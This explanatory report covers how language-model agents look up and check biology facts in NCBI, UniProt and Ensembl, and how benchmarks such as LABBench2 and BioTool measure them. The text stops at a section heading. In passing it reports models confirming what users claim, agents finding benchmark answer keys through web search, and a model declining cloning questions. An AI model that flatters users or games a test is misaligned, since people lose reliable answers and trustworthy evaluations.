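# How reliable are language-model agents that check facts against databases and APIs?

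## How does a language-model agent check a fact against a database?

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns learned from a very large amount of text. A language-model agent runs such a model in a loop. The model chooses an action, such as a database query, reads the result, and then either acts again or gives its answer. Biologists now use these agents to look up genes, proteins, genetic variants and papers, and to check statements about them. The reliability of a check depends on the model, the query, the database, and the software that carries information between them.

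### Why memory is a poor source of exact facts

A model can also answer closed-book, from memory and without tools. This works badly for facts that can't be inferred from other facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of birthdays. Nothing about a person's name predicts the date, so a model that has not memorised it can only guess. If 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, their analysis implies that a model fresh from that training will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Chromosome positions and database codes are much the same kind of fact. Readers can't identify a guess from its wording, because models deliver accurate and invented content with equal fluency, as Sharpton, Davis and Alexiev (2026) point out in *A practical risk framework for large language model use in life science research*. They also point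 out that models have no training data after a cutoff date.

Language models recall some codes more accurately than others. Pericharla, Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi (2025), in *From Memorization to Generalization*, asked models for the codes of biomedical terms ranging from common to rare. Given a protein name, OpenAI's GPT-4o produced the right gene symbol 95.3% of the time. It produced the right code for only 35.6% of terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what gene products do and where they act, and 8.8% of terms from the Human Phenotype Ontology, which catalogues signs of disease. The gene symbol TP53 resembles the name "tumor protein p53", but the code for tremor, HP:0001337, bears no resemblance to the term.

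The unevenness has persisted in models newer than GPT-4o. In *PRAXIS*, Ma, Song and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 write 80 structured biology cases without tools, then looked up every code in the relevant database. They found errors in 13 of 30 drug cases and in 3 of 10 cases from cryo-electron microscopy, a method of imaging molecules. The 30 cases on proteins, gene editing and large-scale molecular data had none. These samples are small. Ten of the 13 drug errors gave the drug a related code or a slightly wrong chemical form, and the other three were codes that matched no entry. A code with no entry is easy to catch, but a wrong code that matches a real entry sends all later work to the wrong molecule.

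Sequences are even harder, because one wrong letter makes the answer wrong. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a set of more than 1,900 biology research tasks, found that models were unreliable on exact DNA sequences even when the operation was simple.

An agent that looks up a fact reads it from a source instead of recalling it, so the lookup helps only if the source contains the fact. Shang, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking large language models for genomic knowledge with GeneTuring*, asked GPT-4o to convert gene codes into official gene symbols. It was wrong 99% of the time from memory but right 99% of the time with web access. Web access made almost no difference to questions about single-nucleotide polymorphisms (SNPs), one-letter variations in DNA, probably because few web pages mention any particular SNP. A version of GPT-4o connected directly to the underlying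 databases located every SNP correctly.

Access to databases and tools improves accuracy consistently and by a large margin, but the improvement is far from complete. In *GeneGenie*, Abdelsalam, El-Safty and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the 1,600 questions of the updated GeneTuring benchmark. The best model without tools gave 253 exactly correct answers (15.8%), and the best with databases and tools gave 1,158 (72.4%). Some of the remaining misses were only format differences, such as a Latin species name in place of the common one, but others were real errors made despite access to the databases. Sharpton and colleagues describe tools as relocating the verification problem, because a model that retrieves a source can still misread it.

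### The databases and the software around the model

A handful of public databases recur in nearly all of this work.

- The US National Center for Biotechnology Information (NCBI) runs a large family of databases on genes, proteins, sequences and variants; its search system, Entrez, covered 38 of them when Jin, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *GeneGPT*, described it.
- UniProt holds protein sequences, with names, functions and links to the corresponding genes.
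- Ensembl holds annotated genomes, including the position of each gene.
- ClinVar, one of NCBI's databases, holds laboratories' classifications of human genetic variants and their relation to disease.
- PubMed holds references and abstracts of biomedical papers, of which the literature service Europe PMC carries 40.7 million, according to *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026).

Each entry in such a database is called a record, and the code that names it is called an identifier. A gene has different identifiers in NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt, and usually has several names too.

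People search these databases through web pages, while programs use an API, an interface that accepts requests in a fixed format. NCBI's main API, the E-utilities, takes requests written as web addresses. Its esearch function returns a list of identifiers that match a search term. Given identifiers, efetch returns the full records and esummary returns summaries.

The model cannot send a request to the database directly. It writes a tool call, which is structured text containing the name of a tool and its arguments, and other software executes the call. A wrapper is the code between the agent and the API that builds the request and selects which returned fields the agent sees. The harness surrounds these parts and supplies the instructions, the set of tools, the search budget and the rules for stopping. Cloudflare, which provides infrastructure for agents, says a harness's usual jobs include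 building the prompt, running the model and coordinating the tools. The harness can affect results more than the choice of model does. In the GeneGenie experiment, all six models used the same harness and gave between 952 and 1,158 correct answers.

### One lookup, from claim to verdict

Jin and colleagues published a real pair of NCBI calls for the human gene LMP10, along with the records that came back. They were looking for the gene's official symbol, but the records also give the gene's location, so an agent could use them to show that the claim "LMP10 lies on chromosome 8" is false.

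The agent first has to break the claim into parts it can search for: a gene (LMP10), an organism (human), a property (the chromosome) and a claimed value (8). It can easily drop the word "human" at this step, which affects the later steps. The agent may also skip the lookup and answer from memory.

The agent then needs to choose a database. NCBI Gene fits because it has a record for each gene with its names and location. PubMed is not a reference for gene locations, and a search there could return many papers that mention the gene without giving its location.

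The third step is to find the gene's identifier. LMP10 is an alias rather than the official symbol, and a search for it across all fields of NCBI Gene returned three identifiers: 5699, 8138 and 19171. The request allowed up to five results. A limit of two would have left out one record, and an agent would have missed the omission unless it compared the total number of matches with the number returned. A model that supplied an identifier from memory instead of searching could have opened the record of another gene.

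The agent then uses the identifiers in a second call to fetch the records. The arguments must be exact, since a gene's name given in place of an identifier will not retrieve the right record. The server can also fail or reject the request; Abdelsalam and colleagues had to limit their system to three requests a second, or ten with a registered key.

Three records came back. The first was Psmb10, a house mouse gene on chromosome 8. The second was PSMB10, the human gene, on chromosome 16 in band 16q22.1, with LMP10 among its aliases. The third was an obsolete human record with no location, only a notice that record 5699 had replaced it. If the wrapper passed on only the first result to save space, the agent would receive information about the wrong species and no error message. This is a silent failure, a call that appears to succeed but returns incomplete or altered information without warning.

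The agent then reads the records. It has to match the organism and recognize that the obsolete record and record 5699 describe the same gene. The mouse record could mislead it, because "chromosome 8" there matches the false claim exactly.

Finally, the agent labels the claim "supported", "contradicted" or "not enough information". Here record 5699 contradicts the claim. An agent could still read the record correctly but answer from memory. If the search had found nothing, "contradicted" would have been the wrong verdict, because an empty result can come from a misspelt query as easily as from a nonexistent gene.

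A correct verdict normally requires every one of these steps to succeed. If each of six independent steps succeeded 95% of the time, all six would succeed about 74% of the time (0.95⁶). Real steps are not independent and agents sometimes recover from errors, so this figure is only an illustration, but test results also suggest that completing every step matters. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) attributes high scores on database questions mainly to runs in which the agent found the source, retrieved the records and inferred the answer. Laurent and colleagues drew the database questions in LABBench2 from a much wider range of sources than NCBI alone, and these questions remained among the hardest in the benchmark even for models with web search and code execution.

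### GeneGPT and its successors

The LMP10 lookup comes from the prompt of GeneGPT, a system developed at the US National Library of Medicine. Its developers believed their work was the first study of a language model equipped with specialised web APIs. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on program code, without retraining it. The prompt contained a short instruction, a description of the NCBI interfaces, a few worked examples and the question. Each example showed a web address in square brackets, then an arrow, then the database's reply.

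Codex imitated the pattern. When it wrote an arrow, the surrounding software paused generation, sent the last web address in the text to NCBI and pasted the raw reply after the arrow. Codex then continued writing with the reply as part of its input, and could make more calls the same way. A blank line marked the end of the output, and the software extracted the answer.

The examples in GeneGPT's prompt mattered far more than the written documentation. With only the documentation, GeneGPT failed on every task. With only the LMP10 example, it did about as well as with the full prompt, except on tasks that require matching a DNA sequence to a genome. Adding one example of such a match produced the best version. Jin and colleagues compared GeneGPT with systems including ChatGPT and the new Bing, Microsoft's search engine with a language model attached, on nine tasks from the original GeneTuring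 benchmark, with 50 questions each.

| Task | ChatGPT | New Bing | GeneGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convert an Ensembl code to a gene symbol | 0.00 | 0.85 | 1.00 |
| Locate a SNP | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Locate a gene | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Name the genes linked to a disease | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Match DNA to the human genome | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |
| Average of all nine tasks | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.83 |

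The comparison is not perfectly even, because people graded the other systems' answers, while GeneGPT's were graded by a mostly automatic and stricter test of exact matches. The benefit also varied widely around the average. Direct access to NCBI greatly improved scores on SNP questions, but it did only slightly better than a web search on gene locations and worse on diseases, which many web pages discuss.

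These scores are out of date because OpenAI has withdrawn the models behind GeneGPT. In *From Single to Multi-Agent Reasoning*, Abedini, Shami and Silvello (2026) rebuilt the system on GPT-4o-mini, which did not reliably write web addresses in the format the software expected. Their successor, GenomAgent, divides the work among several agents and queries other gene databases alongside NCBI. It averaged 0.93 on the same nine tasks, but they did not test which part of the design produced the gain. *Beyond GeneGPT* (2025) also uses several agents, built on openly available models, and *Nano Bio-Agents (NBA)* (2025) aims to make small models good enough. GeneGenie sends every question through the same five stages, from planning to final answer. *EMBL AI Librarian* lets other agents search the literature in plain language, and *Gene-R1* mentions an agent that checks its own draft against several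 databases.

Progress has been uneven. On the newer GeneTuring questions, GeneGenie scored only 0.36 for gene location, the same kind of fact as in the LMP10 example. GenomAgent scored 0.96 on the older set, but the questions differ, so the two scores can't be used to rank the systems.

### Answering a question and checking a claim

GeneTuring mostly measures how well a system answers questions such as "Which chromosome is LMP10 on?" Checking a claim is a related but separate task, in which the system is given a statement such as "LMP10 is on chromosome 8" and must judge whether it is correct.

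Kalai and colleagues show mathematically that producing valid statements is harder than recognising them, which makes the verdict easier in one respect. They imagine a test in which half the statements are valid and half are errors, and use the model's own probabilities to sort them. The model's error rate when generating statements is then at least roughly twice its error rate when sorting them. The bound is tightest where wrong answers greatly outnumber right ones, as with birthdays or identifiers.

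Scores on the two tasks therefore can't be compared directly. A random guess at a human gene's chromosome, out of 22 numbered ones plus X and Y, is right about 4% of the time, while a random choice between "supported" and "contradicted" is right half the time. An accuracy of 70% would be respectable for naming the chromosome but weak for judging a claim about it.

A claim is also difficult to check because, unlike an open question, it already contains an answer the agent can agree with. Sharpton and colleagues describe a systematic tendency in language models to confirm what users say, which they attribute to training that rewards responses that seem helpful. An agent with that tendency, looking for "chromosome 8", would find it in the mouse record.

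Many claims in biology have no single record that settles them. *EMBL AI Librarian* tests claim checking separately from question answering, on 419 claims about interactions between proteins and between signalling molecules and their receptors. The agent gathers evidence from several papers and decides whether it supports the claim, refutes it or leaves it uncertain. The score is the share of verdicts that match the experts'. "Uncertain" can therefore be a correct answer, unlike in most question-answering tests. Kalai and colleagues observe that those tests usually give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, which makes guessing the better strategy.

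## How is reliability measured in different kinds of task?

Agents that use databases do at least five kinds of work, and testers need a different definition of success for each. For example, an agent that names the wrong chromosome is wrong, but one that finds 180 of the 200 records matching a query is partly right, and whether that is enough depends on what the records are for.

| Task | What counts as success | Main measures |
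|---|---|---|
| Look up one value | The value matches the reference answer | Accuracy, plus coverage and precision if the agent may decline |
| Retrieve a complete set of records | The set holds every matching record and no others | Recall, precision, exact match |
| Judge a claim | The verdict matches the experts' verdict | Agreement, plus error rates for each verdict |
| Check a reference | The paper exists, its details are right and it supports the statement | Share of bad references caught, false positive rate |
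| Run a multi-step analysis | The result is right and the steps behind it are sound | Pass rate, separate scores for steps |

### Five definitions of success

Looking up a single value is the easiest task to grade, although the grader still has to decide which formatting differences to accept. Grading is harder when the agent may decline to answer. In that case, *EMBL AI Librarian* reports three numbers. Coverage is the share of questions the agent answers, precision is the share of those answers that are correct, and accuracy is the share of all questions it answers correctly. Accuracy equals coverage times precision.

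Coverage, precision and accuracy can move in different directions. On database questions from LAB-Bench, a 2024 set of biology research tasks, GPT-4o answered 46.7% of the questions and was right on 42.8% of those, for an accuracy of 20.0%. With a literature search tool, it answered only 32.9%, but its precision rose to 53.8%, and its accuracy fell slightly to 17.7%. The second test used only the public part of the questions, about 80% of them. A researcher who looks up the unanswered questions by hand might well prefer the version with the search tool.

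When an agent retrieves a set of records, recall is the share of all matching records that it found, and precision is the share of the records it returned that match. If 200 records match and the agent returns 180 of them and nothing else, precision is 100% and recall is 90%. A user can't tell from the list that 20 are missing. That may be acceptable for a rough survey, but not for finding the earliest known sample of a virus, which may be among the missing records. Testers need to know the complete set to measure recall, so they need a trustworthy query of their own. VirBench, a benchmark for retrieving viral sequences, tests this kind of task.

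The usual score for claim checking is agreement with experts, which counts all errors equally. If 95 of 100 claims are true, a checker that labels every claim "supported" reaches 95% agreement but catches none of the false claims. Testers can reveal this problem by reporting results for each verdict separately, including the false positive rate, which is the share of correct claims that the agent wrongly flags. When the correct verdict is "not enough information", they also need to count wrong answers of "contradicted" separately from wrong answers of "supported", since the two mistakes have different consequences.

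Checking a reference means confirming that the paper exists, that the title, authors and identifier belong together, and that the paper supports the sentence that cites it. A checker that only tests whether a DOI works will miss a DOI that leads to a real paper on another subject. *EMBL AI Librarian* uses the ScholarQABench benchmark, which covers the third check for citations an agent writes itself. Its citation recall measures whether every statement that needs a source has adequate ones, and its citation precision measures whether each cited source is relevant and necessary. Someone checking another author's reference list also needs to know how many bad references the agent catches and how many good ones it wrongly flags.

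Multi-step analyses rarely have one answer that captures all the work. In *LifeSciBench*, experts wrote a marking scheme for each task. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind, earned an average score of 0.576 but passed only 36.1% of the tasks. A pass requires a score of at least 70% on a task, according to OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench*. Because the average includes credit for half-finished work, the pass rate is closer to the share of analyses a biologist could use.

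Testers can also score the parts of an analysis separately. *Can AI agents actually do bioinformatics?* (Cribbs) describes FlowBench, which has separate scores for planning an analysis, responding to faults and interpreting results. On planning, most of the 23 models scored at or near 100% when the request named the software to use, but every model scored between 44% and 57% when the request gave only the biological goal. Averaging the two planning scores would hide this difference. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) similarly found that agents could build the right overall pipeline and still fail when the testers corrupted an input or added decoy files.

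### Grading the answer and grading the calls

Most benchmarks grade only the final answer. This takes little effort and lets testers compare agents that work in very different ways, but a correct answer doesn't show that the agent looked anything up.

When a test scores only the final answer, an agent can get full marks without checking the database. For example, if asked for the official symbol of the human gene LMP10, one agent might search NCBI Gene, open record 5699 and answer "PSMB10", while another gives the same answer from memory. GPT-4o recalled nearly all the gene symbols in the test by Pericharla and colleagues, so an agent could pass a long test of well-known genes without a working database connection, then invent an answer for the first obscure one.

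Testers can ask an agent the same questions without tools to estimate how much memory contributes to its answers. They can also inspect a log of each tool call, its arguments and the reply to see whether the agent chose a suitable database, opened the right record and gave an answer that agrees with it. The system in *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* keeps such a log for each run, and its developers use it to trace errors to planning, retrieval, analysis, tool execution or report writing.

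A grader that expects one particular call will fail agents that took another valid route, since NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt can all lead to the right gene. FlowBench reduces this problem by accepting any of several tool combinations that its developers registered in advance. A logged call also doesn't prove that the agent used the reply. For checking facts, the most informative figure is the share of answers that are correct and agree with a relevant record the agent opened.

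### Success once and success every time

A language model usually picks its words with some randomness, so the same agent can send different queries when it gets the same question twice. Testing each question only once can't show this variation. Cribbs mentions an Anthropic case study in which leading models retrieved one viral dataset in three different ways on three identical runs.

There are two common ways to score repeated tries. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k tries succeeds. Pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If each try at a question succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then:

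- pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k
- pass^k = p^k

With one try, pass@k and pass^k both equal the agent's success rate, p. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation*, for instance, reports pass@1 by default and averages several trials on smaller benchmarks to reduce variance. The two measures diverge quickly as the number of tries grows. For an agent that succeeds 90% of the time, pass@8 (the chance that at least one of eight tries succeeds) is 99.999999%, while pass^8 (the chance that all eight succeed) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%.

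*tau-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent completes the same task in all k tries. The benchmark tests customer-service agents, which talk with simulated customers and use tools to read and change the databases of a fictional shop and airline while following the company's rules. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single try, and its pass^8 on the shop tasks was below 25%. The measure suits customer service because a company handles the same request from many customers and has to get it right each time.

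In practice, testers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a question, the standard estimates are:

- pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
- pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. Suppose the agent succeeds in three of four runs. All six possible pairs of runs contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@2 is 100%. Only three pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 50%. Benchmarks then average these figures over all their questions.

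The 43% in the earlier example assumes that every question has the same 90% chance of success. An agent that always answers nine questions in ten correctly and always misses the tenth would also average 90%, but its pass^8 would be 90%. The average of p⁸ over a set of questions is never lower than the eighth power of the average p. Testers therefore have to repeat each question to measure pass^8, because they can't calculate it from an overall accuracy score. Asking several times and taking the majority answer will help an agent that errs at random, but not one that makes the same mistake every time.

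Pass@k makes sense when something else can pick out the successful try, as a test suite can for a computer program. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) reports this kind of result, with the best of ten submissions ranking above the 95th percentile of human experts on an RNA prediction task. Someone who asks an agent for a fact usually has no such test and can't tell which of eight answers is the right one, so pass^k is much closer to what they need.

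### LAB-Bench and LABBench2

LAB-Bench and its successor LABBench2 have separate categories for database access, which makes them more useful here than most general science tests. The original used multiple-choice questions. Its database category, DbQA, asked about specific entries, sometimes across several databases, and few models had search tools when it came out. According to *EMBL AI Librarian*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered only 25.4% of the DbQA questions and got 12.8% of the full set right. The much later GPT-5.4 scored 37.5% with no external evidence, and human experts scored 74.8%. With a literature search, GPT-5.4 scored 36.2%, but papers seldom contain the specific database entry a question asks about.

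For LABBench2, Laurent and colleagues wrote new database questions instead of rewording the old ones. They used a language model to analyse 1,000 recent papers on bioRxiv, a site where biologists post papers before publication, and recorded where each paper's data came from or went. They ranked these sources by how often they appeared, edited the top of the list by hand, and added sources suggested by their own experts, for a total of 43. Biologists then drafted questions specific to these sources, and several rounds of review and revision produced the final 86 questions, which form the DbQA2 category.

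Laurent and colleagues asked for obscure details so that models couldn't answer from their training. This seems to have worked, as GPT-5.2 without tools got 7.0% of DbQA2 right in their tests. The answers are also open-ended, so models can't get help from a list of options. Across the categories the two benchmarks share, models scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower on LABBench2.

Tools helped most where the answer was in ordinary text. The leaderboard published by Laurent and colleagues lists these best scores in the categories where an agent has to find its own source:

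| What the agent has to find and read | Best model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical trials | GPT-5.2 Pro | 93.3% |
| Patents | GPT-5.2 Pro | 90.9% |
| Text of research papers | GPT-5.2 Pro | 85.1% |
| Tables in papers | GPT-5.2 Pro | 70.0% |
| Database records (DbQA2) | Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3% |
| Figures in papers | GPT-5.2 | 42.6% |
| Supplementary files | GPT-5.2 Pro | 36.8% |

Web search takes an agent directly to the text of a patent or trial, but a database question requires more steps. Laurent and colleagues point out that the agent has to navigate a specialised site, pick the right record from several with similar names, and understand how the database arranges its fields and identifiers. Supplementary files were harder still, probably because they come in many formats.

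*Bioinfoysis Technical Report* gives DbQA2 scores for later models. GPT-5.5 scored 7.8% alone and 37.2% inside the Bioinfoysis harness. Kimi-K2.6 rose from 1.6% to 30.2%, and GLM-5.2 from zero to 20.9%. The models scored so low without the harness that memory can explain few of the correct answers, so most must have come from the lookup. In some of the remaining failures, downloads timed out, code never finished, or the agent declined to answer because it could not reach a specialised database or a particular version of one. In others, the agent obtained the data but used the wrong field or record, divided by the wrong total, or miscalculated.

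Newer models score much higher on LABBench2 as a whole. Tabbit's *Google's official benchmarks and reproduction boundaries* (2026) reproduces Google's September 2026 table, in which six models score between 80.1% and 86.2%, with Gemini 3.8 Flash first and Claude Opus 5 second at 84.2%. The best overall score on the older leaderboard was 60.9%, by GPT-5.2 with tools. Google's table has no separate figure for DbQA2 and doesn't list the tools the models had. Only 86 of the 1,912 tasks (4.5%) are database questions, so if every task counts equally, a model could fail all of them and still score 95%. The totals are good evidence of general progress in biology tasks, but they don't establish how well the newest models use databases.

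### Separating access from analysis

When an agent gets a database question wrong, it may have failed to find the data or failed to use it. LABBench2 can distinguish these failures for questions about DNA and protein sequences. Its SeqQA2 category has 20 types of task, such as calculating what share of the letters in a DNA sequence are G or C, with 20 questions of each type. For many of these, testers can put the sequence in the question, attach it as a file, or name it and leave the agent to retrieve it, while keeping the task otherwise the same. Laurent and colleagues included the first two options to show how much of a poor score comes from retrieval.

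Models did slightly better with inline sequences than with files, and very poorly when they had to retrieve the sequence, even with the latest tools. GPT-5.2 without tools scored 9.5% in retrieval mode. Since the calculation is the same in every mode, the extra failures come from getting the right sequence. The interface for GPT-5.2 Pro didn't accept the necessary file types, which lowered its file scores for reasons unrelated to biology. On the cloning tasks, however, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 with tools did better with files than with inline text, probably because those sequences often run to 3,000 letters or more and code can read a file without the model having to copy the sequence.

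The questions about figures allow a similar comparison with exact numbers. GPT-5.2 had the best score in all three versions: 66.3% when it received the figure as an image, 64.4% when it received the whole paper, and 42.6% when it had to find the paper itself. Its score fell by about 2 points when it had to pick out the right figure within a paper, and by another 22 when it also had to find the paper. A developer who saw only the 42.6% might work on how the model reads figures and overlook search, which is an equally promising place to start.

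### What can distort a score

Small tests produce noisy scores. Each DbQA2 question is worth 1.2 percentage points, and with sampling error alone, Gemini 3 Pro's score of 45.3% could reflect a true score anywhere from about 35% to 56%. Generality Labs, which maintains a separate version of Laurent and colleagues' benchmark, measured GPT-5.2 without tools at 5.8% on DbQA2, a difference of one question from the 7.0% in the original paper.

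Averaging repeated runs can also change the ranking. An earlier version of the leaderboard by Laurent and colleagues listed Gemini 3 Pro first on SeqQA2 with 52.5%. A later version, which averages repeated runs, lists Claude Opus 4.6 first with 44.2%. Both versions list 33 runs, so the change probably comes from the averaging rather than from new results.

Databases change after the tester writes the answer key. Curators merge records, rename genes and add new entries, and one of the three records in the LMP10 search had already become obsolete. An agent that reads the current database correctly can therefore be marked wrong because the key is out of date. This is especially likely for questions that ask for a count or a complete list. Testers can date each answer, keep a fixed copy of the database, or regenerate the key with a trusted query on the day of the test.

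A fixed copy leads to a choice between simulated and live tools. Simulated tools always return the same reply to the same call, so testers can repeat a run exactly and introduce faults on purpose. But they leave out slow servers, request limits and undocumented changes, which cause some of the failures in real use. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* describes a benchmark that gives agents an isolated workspace with the data files already in it. This is a reasonable way to test analysis, but high scores there are weak evidence of whether an agent could have obtained the files. In live tests, when a download times out, as some did in the Bioinfoysis runs, the agent gets a lower score partly because of the server. Testers can handle this by recording tool failures separately from wrong answers.

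A model may have seen a public benchmark during training, and an agent with web search may find the answer key during the test. Laurent and colleagues have put the LABBench2 tasks online, which helps other researchers reproduce the results but exposes the tasks to both problems. Princeton University's *SciConBench*, a test of drawing scientific conclusions from web sources, blocks agents from looking up the reference answers and adds new questions every month. The new questions also help researchers detect leaked answers, because a model that does much better on old questions than on new ones of equal difficulty has probably seen the old ones.

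Automatic graders make mistakes too. SeqQA2 checks answers with fixed code, and the Bioinfoysis developers found that several of its design questions have more than one biologically valid answer, some of which the code may reject. The code can also reject an answer for its units or number format even when the analysis behind it was largely correct. DbQA2 uses a model judge, which handles differences in wording better but can accept a wrong answer that sounds right.

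The effect of a lenient judge depends on how good the agent is. If a is the agent's true accuracy, f the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, and r the share of right answers that it rejects, then:

measured accuracy = a(1 − r) + (1 − a)f

If a judge accepted 5% of wrong answers and rejected no right ones, a true accuracy of 45% would be measured as about 48%, but a true accuracy of 7% would be measured as almost 12%, which is two thirds too high. Judge errors therefore matter most on hard categories such as DbQA2, where most answers are wrong.

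Judges can also refuse to grade. In the Generality Labs test, the judge left 9 of 168 answers about research papers unscored, and the reported accuracy of 79.9% covers only the other 159. Counting the nine as wrong would lower it to 75.6%, and counting them as right would raise it to 81.0%. The model under test can refuse as well. GPT-5.2 declined about 40% of the 14 cloning questions on biosecurity grounds, so its low score on them partly reflects its safety rules rather than its knowledge of cloning.

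The only way to find f and r is to compare the judge with people. Experts grade a sample of answers without seeing the judge's marks, and the testers then report wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected answers separately. A single agreement figure isn't enough, because if 93 of 100 answers are wrong, a useless judge that rejects everything still agrees with the experts 93% of the time. The sample should include plenty of right and wrong answers from every system being compared, because a judge may be more likely to accept answers written in one model's style than in another's.

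## Does the agent choose the right database, identifier and query?

An agent can make four kinds of error before a database returns anything. It can use the wrong tool, the wrong database or parameter, or the wrong identifier, or it can write a malformed call that the server can't run. The LMP10 lookup includes examples of the first three, and a search for goat variants includes one of the fourth.

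| Error | Example | Likely reply |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent sends the name "LMP10" to BLAST, NCBI's tool for comparing DNA or protein sequences | An error or no match |
| Wrong database or parameter | The agent searches NCBI Gene without restricting the search to humans | Human and mouse records together |
| Wrong identifier | The agent fetches record 19171 instead of 5699 | A complete record of the mouse gene |
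| Malformed call | The agent writes "goat" where Ensembl accepts only "capra_hircus" | An error message |

A malformed call usually does the least harm, because an agent that reads the error message can try again. A wrong identifier is harder to notice, because the reply has the same form as a correct one. The categories overlap a little, since "goat" is also a wrong parameter value, but Ensembl happens to reject it.

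### The BioTool test of single calls

*BioTool* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can turn a biologist's question into the right API call. It covers 34 tools from NCBI, UniProt and Ensembl, with 124 endpoints in total. An endpoint is a single function of an API, such as fetching a sequence by its identifier.

They worked backwards from calls to questions. They selected biologically meaningful arguments, such as gene symbols and UniProt codes, and combined them at random into candidate calls. They ran each call and discarded those that failed, timed out, returned nothing or closely resembled another call. OpenAI's o3 model then read each remaining call and its reply, and wrote questions that the reply could answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 filtered out pairs whose reply didn't help answer the question, and people with at least college-level training in bioinformatics corrected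 or removed the remaining poor pairs. This left 7,040 question-call pairs, of which 1,408 form the test set.

Every question therefore has an answer in the database, so the test can't measure how a model handles an empty result. Each question also has only one reference call, even if other calls would answer it equally well.

To score a model, Gao and colleagues compare replies instead of calls. For question i, oᵢ is the reply to the reference call and ôᵢ is the reply to the model's call. A second model, MedCPT, converts each reply into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Sim(ôᵢ, oᵢ) is the similarity of the two lists, which is 1 for identical replies and is set to 0 if the call fails. Over n questions:

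- BioTool score = (1/n) Σ Sim(ôᵢ, oᵢ)
- call success rate = (1/n) Σ 1[Sim(ôᵢ, oᵢ) > 0]
- exact match = (1/n) Σ 1[Sim(ôᵢ, oᵢ) = 1]

The term 1[…] equals 1 when the condition in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. The paper prints the first formula without the division by n, but its results run from 0 to 100, so they appear to be averages expressed as percentages.

### Why a successful call can fetch the wrong record

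The success rate counts any call that returns data. If an agent fetched the mouse gene Psmb10 for a question about humans, NCBI would return a full record and the call would count as a success.

The similarity score would probably not reveal the mistake either. The mouse and human records share a layout, nearly the same gene name and many of the same words. They differ in organism, chromosome and identifier, which take up little of the text but are what matters for the claim. MedCPT was trained on records of PubMed searches to match queries with relevant articles, so it is better suited to detecting a shared topic than a one-digit change in a code.

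Exact match has the opposite weakness, because it rejects many calls that would serve the user well. One BioTool question asks for concise definitions of the major severe immunodeficiency disorders. The reference call requests only the "definition" field and sorts the results by identifier. A model that also requested the disease names would get a more useful reply but fail the exact-match test. The instructions to o3 made such mismatches more likely, since they told it to leave out routine settings and to replace numerical thresholds with words such as "strong", from which a model can't recover a value such as 0.5.

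The share of calls that fetched the right record must lie between the exact-match rate and the success rate, which are far apart for most models.

| Model | BioTool score | Call success | Exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 55.4 | 64.4% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.2 | 86.2% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.4 | 89.4% | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, before training on BioTool | 63.1 | 73.3% | 3.6% |
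| Qwen3-4B, after | 93.6 | 97.8% | 42.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, after | 86.1 | 93.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after | 89.2 | 95.1% | 30.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, after | 91.2 | 96.6% | 31.2% |

The gap was widest on UniProt. All of Claude Sonnet 4.5's UniProt calls succeeded and their replies had an average similarity of 87.3, but only 1.1% matched exactly. Comparing the identifiers in the two replies would be a better test, because it would ignore differences in sorting and layout and still detect a wrong protein.

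### What training on database calls teaches a model

The four small models in the table have 4 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), far fewer than the commercial models. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the small models, or trained them further, on example pairs from BioTool. The commercial models, all from 2025, were given only the information in their prompts. After fine-tuning, all four small models scored higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5.

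Much of the difference comes from conventions that a model can learn quickly. Training on about 560 pairs, a tenth of the data, raised Qwen3-4B's score by 23.2 points and put it ahead of Claude. The rest of the data added only 7.2 points to that score but another 20.1 points to its exact-match score, so the later examples mainly helped it imitate details of the reference calls.

The goat question involves one such convention. The task is to find which pairs of variants in a stretch of chromosome 29 have strong linkage, meaning that goats tend to inherit them together. Claude used the question's wording, "goat" and "NextGen", and received an error. The trained model supplied the names Ensembl requires, "capra_hircus" and "NextGen:All". However, it set its threshold on a different measure of linkage than the reference call did, so its query, though reasonable, could return a different list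 of pairs.

Training helped much less with unfamiliar functions. In a second experiment, Gao and colleagues tested only functions that were absent from the training data. Qwen3-4B then scored 84.1, barely ahead of the untrained GPT-5.1-Codex at 83.5, and its calls succeeded slightly less often than GPT-5.1-Codex's. It kept a large lead in exact match, 25.7% to 3.8%. A laboratory that always queries the same few databases could benefit from a small trained model, but the model would probably offer little advantage on a newly added database.

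GPT-5.1 scored low overall because only 16.6% of its NCBI calls succeeded, compared with 97.9% of its UniProt calls. When its NCBI calls succeeded, the average similarity was about 0.93, the same as Claude's. Gao and colleagues attribute the failures to NCBI's strict identifier formats and nested parameters. Their test allows only one call per question, whereas an agent working in a loop would see the error and could correct the format. The success rates therefore probably understate what these models achieve as agents. A second attempt is less likely to help when a call returns the wrong record without an error.

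### Missing, extra and wrong arguments

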